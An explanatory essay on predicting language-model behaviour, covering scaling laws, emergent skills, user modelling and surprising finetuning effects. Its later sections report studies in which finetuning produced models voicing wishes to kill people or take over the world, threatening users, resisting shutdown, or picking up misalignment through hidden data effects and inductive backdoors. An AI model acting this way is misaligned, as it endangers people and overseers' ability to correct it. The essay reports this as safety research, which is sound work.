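# Predicting how a language model will behave when it has skills nobody planned, and how its picture of the user shapes its answers

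## What there is to predict, and from what evidence

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It computes how likely each possible next word is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. ChatGPT and Claude are products that companies have built around such models. The companies train a model on very large amounts of text instead of writing out rules for it to follow, so its skills are whatever the training produces, including some that nobody planned. Models trained only to continue text have turned out to be able to do arithmetic, write working programs and infer from a few lines of a message roughly what sort of person wrote it.

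People who release or rely on a language model want to know what it will do in situations where nobody has tried it. An engineer can read an ordinary program's code, but the inside of a language model is billions of unlabelled numbers, so forecasters have to rely on other evidence. A model's ability to guess who is writing makes prediction harder, because if it answers a doctor and a worried teenager differently, a tester who always writes like a tester won't see the difference.

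### How a model is made

Models handle text in tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes parts of words. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. Formally, a language model is the conditional distribution $p(x_i \mid x_1 \ldots x_{i-1})$, the probability of the next token given all the tokens before it. The program then draws a token according to those probabilities, so the same question can get different answers, and a useful forecast usually has to include how often a behaviour occurs. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, notes that a trained network would in theory give the same output for the same input every time. Developers add randomness to get varied text, and rounding in the hardware adds a little more.

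Training has two main phases. In the first, pre-training, developers have the model predict what comes next in an immense collection of text. Whenever it predicts badly, an algorithm slightly adjusts its weights, which are the strengths of the connections between its many simple processing units. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science for policymakers, this phase takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which will continue a recipe as a recipe and an angry forum thread as an angry forum thread.

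Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers show it examples of good answers, reward outputs that people rate highly, and, in subjects such as mathematics and programming, reward correct answers. They alternate between training and testing until the results satisfy them. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that post-training mostly picks out and refines one character, the helpful assistant, from the many that the model learned to imitate in pre-training. They are unsure how complete that account is. If it is even roughly right, the model had many of the assistant's abilities before post-training began.

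A language model can learn skills nobody planned by learning to predict text. Marks and colleagues give the example of a page that asks for 347 × 28 and then begins a worked solution. Continuing the solution correctly takes some grasp of long multiplication. Nobody has to make multiplication a training goal, because training corrects wrong digits like any other wrong predictions.

Guessing what kind of person wrote a text improves a model's predictions in the same way. Suppose a message breaks off after "I can't come tonight, I still have". In this invented example, half the people who write this are schoolchildren, who continue with "homework" 40 per cent of the time, and half are adults, who do so 2 per cent of the time. A model that cannot tell them apart does best by always giving "homework" a probability of 21 per cent. The usual training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability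 the model gave to what actually came next. If we count only whether the next word is "homework", this model's average penalty is 0.51, while a model that can tell the two groups apart from spelling and tone averages 0.39. Education affects vocabulary, and mood affects almost everything a person writes, so similar reductions are available throughout the training text. Training moves the weights towards these lower penalties even though no one has labelled the authors' ages.

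That argument is about incentives and doesn't settle whether networks actually do this. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, tested it on a small scale. He generated 10,000 short documents, each from one of three types of author. The first type believed a set of statements A, the second believed a different set B, and the third believed everything in both, including the contradictions. No document named its author. He then trained a small network to predict the text. A simple classifier fitted to the network's internal state at the fifth token identified the type of author with 98 per cent accuracy. When he started the network in the average state for A-authors, it produced A-statements 89 per cent of the time.

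Experiments on real text give similar but less tidy results. In 2017 Radford and colleagues, whose experiment Andreas reviews, trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews without the star ratings. A single unit came to track whether the reviewer was pleased, and it predicted whether film reviews had good or bad ratings with 92 per cent accuracy. Forcing that unit to its highest or lowest value made the network write glowing or hostile reviews. *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020) describes a dialogue system that stored a list of numbers for each speaker and adjusted it using only word-prediction errors. Speakers of similar age, or from the same country, ended up with similar lists. An ordinary language model, however, is not given a separate list for each speaker. All three networks are also small and old by present standards, and Andreas warns that real models infer their authors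 much less cleanly than his toy model did.

### Can it, will it, and how often

People who ask what a model "does" may be asking about any of three things. Capability is what the model can do when someone makes it try. Propensity is what it tends to do, and how often, when left to respond as usual. The rate is how often a behaviour occurs across the requests that real users send.

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but has a bias about age or gender. Tests on requests that mention neither would show the skill but not the bias. To illustrate with invented numbers, if a second test found that the system favours the young in one out of five requests that give employees' ages, the overall rate of skewed assignments would still depend on how often customers' requests give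 ages. It would be one in 1,000 at a firm where one request in 200 does so, and one in five at a firm whose form attaches everyone's date of birth. In general, if $q(s)$ is the share of requests of type $s$ and $p(s)$ is the probability of the behaviour on such a request, the rate is $\sum_s q(s)\,p(s)$, and a laboratory can measure $p$ quite well while knowing little about $q$.

The inference also fails in the other direction. If the first firm sends 500 requests a year, it has about a 60 per cent chance of seeing no skewed assignments that year. A clean record would therefore be very weak evidence of what the system does when ages are on the form.

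Capability and propensity also differ in that more capability never hurts, while a propensity can be too strong as well as too weak. In psychologists' standard model of test-taking, the chance of success rises with ability. It is $\sigma(a(\theta - b))$, where $\theta$ is the test-taker's ability, $b$ the difficulty of the item, $a$ the sharpness of the transition, and $\sigma$ an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. For propensities, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply two such curves, $\sigma(a(\theta - b_l))\,\sigma(a(b_u - \theta))$, and rescale the product so that the chance of success is 1 in the middle of the band between the limits $b_l$ and $b_u$ and about 1/2 at its edges. They give the example of a system that likes red things and has to choose the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even the slightest preference for red makes the system choose the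 wrong pot. If the blue pot holds $200, the system can like red much more and still choose correctly.

The researchers applied this model to six families of language models. A propensity estimated on one set of tasks predicted behaviour on tasks they had held back, and capability and propensity together predicted better than either did alone. They had deliberately pushed the language models towards one tendency or its opposite, and had written easy questions so that lack of skill would not interfere. The result shows that a propensity can be measured and used to forecast behaviour. It does not show how strong such tendencies are in a language model that nobody has pushed, or how often they would appear with real users.

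Tests can show that a model has a capability much more easily than they can show that it lacks one. One success shows that the model can do the task, but a failure may only mean that the tester phrased the request badly. For this reason, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers it difficult to establish with high confidence that a system cannot perform a given task.

### Four kinds of evidence

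Forecasters can look at the model's training, its test results, its internal activations, and its statements about itself.

Of these kinds of evidence, only the training record exists before the model does. It includes the amount and kind of text, the computing power used, and the behaviour that post-training rewarded. Outsiders seldom see much of it because companies disclose their training data and methods unevenly, partly to protect trade secrets.

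Test results are the most direct evidence of how a model will behave, but they are less reliable under distribution shift, when the model meets situations that differ from those in which developers trained or tested it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which models correctly answered 79 per cent of questions about everyday culture in the United States but 12 per cent of those about Ethiopia. It also notes that a pop-up advertisement on a website can derail an AI system in the middle of a task. Someone who had tested only on American questions and clean web pages would have predicted both cases wrongly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions, may leave out the tools, permissions and users that a system has in actual use. Scores can also mislead without distribution shift, for instance when the test questions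 were in the training text and the model has memorised the answers.

Activations are the numbers a model computes internally while it processes a text. They differ from passage to passage, whereas the weights are fixed once training ends and are the same for every user. In the Amazon network, for example, the sentiment unit's value rose and fell with the review while its connections stayed the same. Anyone who has a copy of the model can record its activations and look for patterns that correlate with some property of the text or its author.

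A user model is what a language model represents about the person it is talking to. Havlík points out that a network's ability to recognise cats is spread over its weights, and no single unit or layer contains it. A user model may likewise be a scattered pattern of activations rather than a separate component that someone designed. The pattern might differ, for example, between messages from children and messages from adults. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) describes a search for such patterns for age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The study used an openly available model because the method requires access to the model's internals. Finding a pattern does not show that it affects the answer, since information can be present in the activations without being used. Radford and colleagues had stronger evidence that their unit affected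 the output, because the reviews changed when they forced its value.

A model's statements about itself are the easiest evidence to collect and the most likely to mislead. Marks and colleagues report that o3, an OpenAI model, sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro, and that a Claude model managing a vending business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. On their account, the model draws on the people in its training text and continues as one of them might. A self-description can therefore be fluent, detailed and false without any intent to deceive. Self-reports can still have value as forecasts, but somebody has to check them against behaviour.

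### Smooth averages and sudden skills

The modern form of the problem dates from the years just after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) described how the average prediction error, or loss, of models of that generation fell along a smooth curve as developers increased model size, training data and computing power together. Because the curve was so regular, a company could use it to estimate in advance how much a given budget would reduce the loss, but not to predict when a particular skill would appear.

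Their plainest example is adding three-digit numbers. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1 per cent of these sums right. The version with 13 billion got 8 per cent right, and the version with 175 billion got 80 per cent. On a broad multiple-choice examination, DeepMind's Gopher did little better than guessing at every size below 6 billion parameters, but scored 60 per cent at 280 billion.

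The two facts are compatible because the loss is an average over a huge variety of text, and any single skill affects only a tiny part of it. Suppose one token in a million is a digit in the answer to a three-digit sum. A model that goes from guessing these digits at random to predicting them all correctly with certainty lowers its penalty on each by about 2.3, but its average loss by only about 0.0000023, which is too small to see on a graph. Ganguli and colleagues compare the loss to a seasonal average and the single skill to the weather on a given day.

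They also expected surprises because a model accepts any input, so a skill can go unnoticed until someone asks for it. In *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators*, Matuschak quotes a press report in which Dario Amodei, formerly OpenAI's vice president of research, recalled the company finding that GPT-3 could speak Italian and program in Python, neither of which it had anticipated. The company learned from a user's tweet that the model could also build websites in JavaScript.

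Ganguli and colleagues tested language models for an unwelcome skill of this kind by giving them short descriptions of defendants arrested in Broward County, Florida, and asking whether each would reoffend, a use they consider wrong. Larger models were more accurate, and the largest, with 52 billion parameters, reached 63 per cent, against 66 per cent for COMPAS, an algorithm designed to score that risk. When the description included race, the same model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones; the ratio for COMPAS was 1.92. No one had trained the model for this task, and a developer who tracked only its loss would not have noticed the ability or the bias.

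The models in these examples are long out of date. By July 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI were solving five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2022, progress came largely from pre-training bigger models with more data and computing power. Since January 2025, the same report says, it has come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer. A curve that relates loss to the scale of pre-training therefore explains less of what an assistant can do than it did for GPT-3. Researchers have also since disputed how sudden the jumps of that period were.

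## Forecasting from scale whether a skill will appear

The simplest way to forecast what a large model will be able to do is to measure smaller ones and extend the trend. Before an expensive training run, a developer trains a series of cheap models by the same recipe, each with more computing power than the last, then fits a curve to their results and reads off its value at the size of the planned model. Researchers call this curve a scaling law. Scaling laws predict the average loss well, but they predict the score on a particular task much less accurately.

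### The curve for the loss

Researchers count training compute in FLOPs, the number of arithmetic operations a training run performs. A common estimate is $C \approx 6ND$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. By this estimate, training a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes about $8.4 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, give two usual forms of the law for the loss:

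$$L(C) = \frac{c}{C^{\gamma}} + h \qquad\qquad L(N,D) = \frac{a}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{D^{\beta}} + e$$

The developer finds the constants by fitting the formula to the small models. The last term, $h$ or $e$, is the loss that would remain however large the model became, because no model can predict text perfectly. If $\gamma$ were 0.05, for example, ten times the compute would remove about 11 per cent of the loss above $h$, and another factor of ten would remove 11 per cent of the remainder. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) reports that curves of this kind have held over a more than ten-million-fold range.

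The formula forecasts only the average loss on similar text, not which skills will improve.

### Jumps in skill and the dispute over metrics

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' scores. GPT-3's arithmetic scores jumped at about $2 \times 10^{22}$ training FLOPs, while those of LaMDA, a Google model, made a similar jump only at about $10^{23}$. Predicting LaMDA's threshold from GPT-3's would have given an answer wrong by a factor of five.

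The best example of a failed forecast in "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than guessing at any size. Its developers suggested that the network's design or training objective might be the cause, and proposed training a model that reads text in both directions. Google later trained PaLM, which has the same general design as GPT-3, with about eight times as much compute. PaLM beat chance without reading text in both directions.

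Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, objected that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose the loss per token falls smoothly with model size. The probability of getting one token right, $p = e^{-L}$, then rises smoothly too. But if an answer has $n$ tokens and counts only when all of them are right, the score is roughly $p^n$. For an answer of ten tokens:

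| Chance that each token is right | Chance that the whole answer is right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2.0 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

Between the first row and the third, the model gets modestly better at each token, while its score rises more than fivefold. A weaker model with a 0.50 chance on each token would get about one answer in 1,000 right. It would most likely score zero on a test of 100 questions, so the ability would look absent. The calculation assumes that errors on different tokens are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that this is untrue, but they found that real scores fell with answer length in roughly this way.

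"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether the scoring method explains sudden jumps in ability, using GPT-3 models doing multiplication and addition. Counting wrong digits instead of wrong answers turned the jump into a gradual improvement. With the strict scoring but many more questions, even the small models did slightly better than chance. The paper also reviewed the emergent abilities that others had reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92 per cent of those abilities appeared under two scoring rules, one requiring an exact match and the other giving full marks or none on a multiple-choice question.

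This explains much of the early evidence but helps less with forecasting. A researcher looking back knows which skill jumped and can search for a measure that rises smoothly, but a forecaster has to choose the measure while all the small models are failing, and must also know how to convert it into the score that matters. For a ten-token answer, the conversion is to raise the per-token accuracy to the tenth power, but there is no such formula for a computer program that could be written correctly in thousands of ways. Wei and colleagues had already found, on six BIG-Bench tasks, that the loss on the correct answers fell while the task scores were still near chance, but the falling loss did not show at what size the scores would start to rise.

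The task score also reflects what users experience. A phone number with nine of its ten digits right is useless, so a customer gains nothing if a new model gets nine digits right where the previous one got eight.

Some jumps also remain when researchers change the metric. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) scored models by the probability they gave to the correct answer and still saw a sudden rise on two multiple-choice tests, including MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained networks to add, changing only the random seed, which sets such things as the starting weights. The results fell into separate clusters even under a continuous measure of error. Two developers using the same recipe could therefore get one model that has a skill and one that lacks it, and a jump between two model sizes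 might partly be luck.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, treats a claim of emergence as stronger if it still holds when the metric, the prompt or the subset of questions changes. But a steep, smooth curve can be as hard to forecast as a real break, because if every small model scores zero, there is no trend to extrapolate in either case.

### Three attempts to see a skill coming

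In 2024 several groups tried to get around the zeros. Ruan and colleagues did this without training any models, using the scores of 77 publicly available base models on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. The models belonged to 21 families, each a set of related models of different sizes. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, so three weighted combinations of the scores accounted for about 97 per cent of the variation. Within a family, the main combination rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute, but the same amount of compute produced a higher value in some families than in others.

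Ruan and colleagues then used these combined scores to predict accuracy on harder tasks. A model's predicted accuracy on a task is $\sigma(\beta^{\top} S + \alpha)$, where $S$ is the model's three combined scores and $\sigma$ is again the S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. They fitted $\beta$ and $\alpha$ on 47 weaker models, none trained with more compute than Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and predicted the results of 30 stronger ones. They chose tasks that Wei and colleagues had labelled emergent, such as unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. The predictions were much closer than those from compute alone, often even when the weaker models were barely above chance. For two arithmetic tasks, they had to cut the compute limit to a quarter of its original value, because too many models under that first limit were already nearly perfect.

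They also published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September on 20 newer models. The forecasts held up, including for a Llama model with 405 billion parameters, 58 times as many as the 7-billion-parameter model that set the limit. But the formulas took the new models' own scores on the standard tests as input, so a developer can use them to predict how a model with known general abilities will do on a harder task. For a model that does not exist yet, the developer must first forecast the standard scores from compute, and any error in that forecast carries over to the prediction for the harder task.

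Snell and colleagues worked with models that fail a task completely. They took checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different stages of training, and finetuned them, which means training them further on examples of one task. Finetuned models began to beat chance at a higher pre-training loss than models that had only seen a few examples in the prompt. In other words, the skill showed up in weaker models, and more finetuning examples moved its appearance earlier still. The researchers described the score by a line that is flat and then rises:

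$$\text{score} = A \cdot \max(E(D) - L,\ 0) + B, \qquad E(D) = k\,(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$$

$L$ is the checkpoint's pre-training loss, $D$ is the number of finetuning examples, and $E(D)$ is the loss at which the score starts to rise. The other letters are fitted constants. To forecast when the skill would appear without finetuning, they fitted the formula to many finetuned checkpoints and set $D$ to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt.

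Checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model alone were enough to predict the point of emergence on four tests to within 0.1 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). The predictions reached 4.3 times ahead in compute on MMLU and 3.9 times on GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, but only 2.3 times on a test of grammatical judgement and 1.9 times on one of common sense.

A tolerance of 0.1 nats can also cover a large difference in model size. In a trial on APPS, a hard programming test on which every Llama 2 model scored below 0.2 per cent, Snell and colleagues forecast that the skill would appear at a loss about 0.15 nats below that of the largest model. On Llama 2's scaling curve, that meant going from 70 billion parameters to about 325 billion, with a plausible range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check the forecast because no such model existed. They contrast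 their forecasts, which reach about four times ahead in compute, with OpenAI's for GPT-4, which reached a thousand times ahead. OpenAI was forecasting tasks on which its small models already scored above chance.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) examines whether a skill appears at a particular loss. The researchers trained more than 30 models of different sizes on different amounts of text from the same collection, and gave them 12 tests in English and Chinese. Models with the same loss had about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight tests, scores improved as soon as the loss began to fall. On the other four, MMLU, GSM8K and two Chinese counterparts, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then rose. On the multiple-choice tests among these four, the probability the models gave to the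 correct answer followed the same pattern.

Once a developer knows such a threshold, they can use the scaling law for the loss to calculate the compute needed to reach it. But somebody has to train a model past the threshold to find it, so this method can't predict when a skill will first appear. A developer also can't apply the figure of 2.2 to another model without checking, because Du and colleagues kept the text collection, the network design and the way of splitting text into tokens fixed, and losses measured on different text aren't directly comparable.

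### Why multiple-choice scores resist forecasting

Multiple-choice tests look as if they should be easy to forecast, since each answer is only a letter or a short phrase. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, followed the calculation of the score through its stages, using five model families and twelve benchmarks. The scorer starts with the probability that the model gives to the correct option among all possible continuations. It then divides this by the total probability of the options on offer:

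$$p_{\text{choices}}(\text{correct}) = \frac{p(\text{correct})}{\sum_i p(\text{option}_i)}$$

The model's answer counts as correct if the correct option has the largest share. On a set of difficult science questions, the logarithm of the first probability had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90 per cent of the questions. After the division, only about 40 per cent of the questions had a correlation that high, and scoring the answers as right or wrong weakened the relationship further.

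Multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast because they also depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small model gives the correct option a probability of 0.02 and its nearest rival 0.01. A larger model gives them 0.04 and 0.05. The larger model gets the question wrong, even though it gives the correct option twice the probability that the small model did. A forecast of the score therefore has to include the probabilities of the wrong options on each question. The Brier score, the smoother scoring rule that had removed jumps in the 2023 study, did not help here because it also depends on how the model divides its probability among the options.

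### How the forecasts have fared since

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025), the largest check on the basic procedure, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see how the score on each changed as pre-training loss fell. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 tasks (39 per cent). On the others, they got worse, rose and then fell, varied too erratically to extrapolate, showed no trend, or improved suddenly.

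Researchers' small choices could also change the result. On a conversational question-answering test, one set of training data looked better than another when Lourie and colleagues measured loss on ordinary web text, but worse when they measured it on program code. A common-sense test gave an up-and-down curve in one laboratory's set-up and a clean one in another's, which used a different number of answer options. Lourie and colleagues drew on existing data from two projects, so 39 per cent is not a general success rate, but it is still strong evidence against assuming that a task has a usable curve without checking.

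More optimistic results soon followed. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that accuracy on several popular benchmarks follows a simple law in training compute, so forecasters do not need to predict the loss first. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network trained to continue accuracy curves from many public models. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve. However, its input includes the accuracies observed so far, so its low average error does not show that it can predict a skill that models have shown no sign of.

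Post-training can also change the scores that models reach with a given amount of pre-training compute. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used about 7,000 model checkpoints to estimate, for each amount of pre-training compute, a score limit that only the best models exceed. They fitted these limits on earlier models and checked them on later ones. On four of six tasks, the share of later models within the limit differed from the intended share by less than 2 percentage points. In mathematics the limit kept rising, so a forecast based on earlier models would have been too low for later models with the same compute.

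The most direct attack on the problem of the zeros came in 2026 from van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, in *Hinted Scaling Laws*. They made a test easier by degrees, for instance by showing the model the first tenth of a worked solution, then the first two tenths, and so on. Small models that scored near zero without help then began to get answers right, and their scores rose smoothly with the amount of help. The researchers fitted one formula to scale and help together:

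$$\text{accuracy} = \max\big(F,\ l + (u-l)\,\sigma(\beta_1 \log_{10} C + \beta_2 H + \beta_3)\big)$$

$H$ is the amount of help, $F$ is the score of models too weak to show the skill, and $l$ and $u$ are the lower and upper ends of the S-shaped curve. Since help and compute enter the same sum, results with help show how steeply accuracy will rise with compute. Setting $H$ to zero then gives the forecast for the original test.

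They tried this on Delphi, a series of models that others had trained to study scaling. Using models trained with at most $10^{20}$ FLOPs, they forecast the GSM8K score of a model trained with a thousand times as much compute to within 3 points of the true 25.9 per cent. A standard curve fitted to the same models gave a forecast 13 points too low, and it was still 12 points too low after they added models trained with up to $10^{22}$ FLOPs. Across all the model families and tests they studied, their method had a median error of 4.3 points, compared with 21 for the standard method.

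These are the best results so far for skills that small models barely show, but they have limitations. The thousandfold forecast used a different kind of hint, in which a stronger model that was given the worked solution influenced each word the small model chose. It also depended on averaging several training runs for most model sizes. With one run per size, the mean error over nine such forecasts rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. The large model already existed, so the result was reconstructed after the fact. According to FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, the Delphi models also have no post-training, unlike the assistants people use.

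### The need for a test

All these methods require somebody to have named the skill and built a test for it. Ruan and colleagues needed scores on the harder task, Snell and colleagues needed examples to train on, and van Adrichem and colleagues needed a worked solution to every problem. OpenAI learned from a user's tweet that GPT-3 could build websites. Better curve-fitting would not have predicted this, because nobody had been measuring that skill in the smaller models. The same problem applies to unexpected behaviour after narrow training and to behaviour too rare to appear in an ordinary test.

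A test can exist before any model passes it, as APPS did for Llama 2. A developer who wonders whether the next model will be able to guess users' ages from a few messages could collect messages from people of known age, score current models on them and try any of these methods. If nobody thinks to test for the skill, the falling loss won't reveal it.

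## Forecasting from training data and architecture how a model will behave

In principle, someone could predict how a model will behave from its training data and its architecture (how the network's units connect and pass information along), including behavior that no existing test measures. This is realistic for the average course of pre-training but much harder for finetuning, where a few thousand examples on one subject can change a model's answers on many others.

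### The order in which models learn to predict words

For *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) trained 18 small models from scratch, six for each of three architectures. One was the transformer, which most current language models use and which can access every earlier token directly. The other two, Mamba and RWKV, carry forward a running summary of the text instead. All 18 models trained on the same collection of web text, and the researchers saved 73 checkpoints of each, 1,314 in total. They also analysed existing transformers with up to 12 billion parameters.

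At each checkpoint they recorded the probability that the model gave to each of about 78,000 words in ordinary sentences that were not in the training text. They then tried to reproduce those probabilities from three simple quantities: how common the word is, how often it follows the four words before it, and how close its meaning is to theirs and to the rest of the sentence so far. For a word $w$ after a context $c$, the formula is

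$$\log p_{\text{model}}(w \mid c) \approx \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log p_1(w) + \beta_2 \log p_5(w \mid c) + \beta_3\,\text{sim}(w,c)$$

Here $p_1$ is the word's frequency, $p_5$ is its probability given the previous four words, and $\text{sim}$ is the similarity in meaning. Refitting the formula at every checkpoint gives the weight of each quantity at that stage of training.

The weights changed in the same order in every model. At first the weight on frequency rose steeply, as the models came to favour common words whatever the context. It then fell while the weight on the preceding four words rose, and then both levelled off. From the 80th training step onwards, the word probabilities of the three architectures correlated with one another at 0.93 or higher.

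So a forecaster could predict the order of these phases in a new model without knowing its architecture. The timing is harder to predict, because larger models entered the phases earlier in one family and later in another. The formula also explains least at the stage when useful skills appear. Its three quantities explained 86 to 98 per cent of the variation in the probabilities at the height of the first phase, when the models had learned little beyond which words are common. In the largest models the share later fell towards a half, and by then those models were starting to beat smaller ones on standard tests. The Mamba and RWKV models were small, with at most 169 million parameters, and nobody had turned any of the models studied into an assistant.

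Knowing how a model processes text sometimes allows a specific forecast. A model that receives words as tokens has no direct access to their spelling, so we would expect it to have trouble counting the r's in "strawberry". Marks and colleagues list this mistake among the odd errors of otherwise capable assistants.

### Insecure code and hostile answers

In 2025 Betley and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o and several other models on programming exchanges in which the assistant wrote insecure code. None of the examples mentioned harming people or seizing power. Yet when the researchers asked the finetuned GPT-4o about unrelated matters, its answers sometimes expressed a willingness to kill people or a wish to take over the world. They called this emergent misalignment, where "misalignment" means behaviour contrary to what developers and users intend.

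*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes two controls that did not have this effect, finetuning on secure code and finetuning on insecure code that the prompt presented as educational. The second control matters more for forecasting, because the assistant's answers contained security holes, as they did in the data that produced the effect, and only the reason for writing them differed.

The size of the effect depends a good deal on the questions asked. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the well-known rate of about 20 per cent comes from eight questions the original researchers picked afterwards for their interesting answers. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6 per cent.

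Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 openly available models. They finetuned one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then had both complete 240 sentence openings. One opening was about what the writer would do to someone who had betrayed their trust. The secure-code copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) wrote about ending the friendship, while the insecure-code copy wrote about threatening the person with a gun and making them beg for their life.

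GPT-4o again became misaligned, but only two of the 12 open models did so in both training runs, which used different random seeds. Those two models each had more than 200 billion parameters. In one run, Llama-3.1-70B became 2.06 points worse on a ten-point scale than its copy trained on secure code. In the other, it became 0.99 points worse, which could have been chance. The result also depended on when training stopped. After 8 of 40 training steps, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93 per cent of the insecure coding but was no more misaligned than its control. Somebody who knew the dataset but not the model, the seed or the stopping point could not have predicted whether the hostile answers would appear.

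Even the length of the answers can matter. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few well-behaved examples seemed to undo the misalignment almost at once, but that this was largely due to a difference in response length between the two sets of examples. A forecast also has to specify which behaviour it predicts. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measures eight behaviours separately and finds that models with similar overall rates of misalignment can differ greatly in which behaviours have changed.

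### Old bird names and number sequences

A second study by Betley and colleagues, *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), found that finetuning on harmless-looking data can have side effects. They finetuned a model to use outdated bird names, and it began to answer other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, for instance by saying that the United States has 38 states. The training examples equally fit a model that used old bird names but was otherwise up to date. Other datasets in the study used material such as city names, and one of the side effects was a pro-Israel slant.

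In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, the connection between the training data and the model's behaviour is not apparent even in hindsight. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a set-up in which a teacher model is told to be obsessed with cats and then continues sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". A student model is finetuned on those numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes says cats. Cloud and colleagues found this effect in GPT-4o, models of the GPT-4.1 class and a small open model. Their other datasets passed on a liking for certain trees, or misalignment.

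The effect depended on teacher and student sharing a starting model. A simplified calculation suggests why. Suppose the student has weights $\theta_0$ and the teacher's trait comes from a small change $\Delta$ to the same weights. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. One step of training the student to copy the teacher, with squared error and step size $\eta$, changes its weights by $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$. The overlap between that step and the teacher's own change is

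$$\Delta^{\top}(\eta J^{\top}J\Delta) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The step therefore never moves the student away from the teacher's change, and usually moves it partway there, even if the text is about numbers and the trait is about cats. If the student starts from different weights, the gap between the outputs is no longer $J\Delta$ and the argument fails.

The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* suggests that the effect also depends on LoRA, a form of finetuning that uses little compute because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones alone. If so, a forecaster would need to know the training method as well as the data and the starting model.

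### How well people guess

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment by accident, so nobody was trying to forecast it. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, by Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), provides a better measure of researchers' foresight. They used automated search to find 6,575 small datasets, most with about 150 exchanges, that each cause one of eight behaviours, such as threatening the user or resisting shutdown. The search favoured datasets that read like ordinary training material and had side effects that were hard to guess. For example, a model finetuned on one dataset of everyday questions and answers responds to criticism with repetitive apologies.

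Twenty-one machine-learning researchers read examples from these datasets and predicted which of the eight behaviours each dataset would cause. In 63 per cent of trials they chose a behaviour that the dataset caused, compared with 50 per cent expected from random guessing, which was high because most datasets caused several behaviours. They chose the behaviour that the search had targeted in 21 per cent of trials, compared with 12.5 per cent by chance.

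GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, scored 86 per cent on the first measure and 57 per cent on the second. Much of the gap arose because the model usually answered "resisting shutdown" when it missed the intended behaviour, and 67 per cent of the datasets in the study caused that behaviour. Someone who gave that answer every time would have done about as well as the researchers. The study included these datasets because they were hard, so we can't use these figures to estimate how often researchers would be wrong about ordinary training data.

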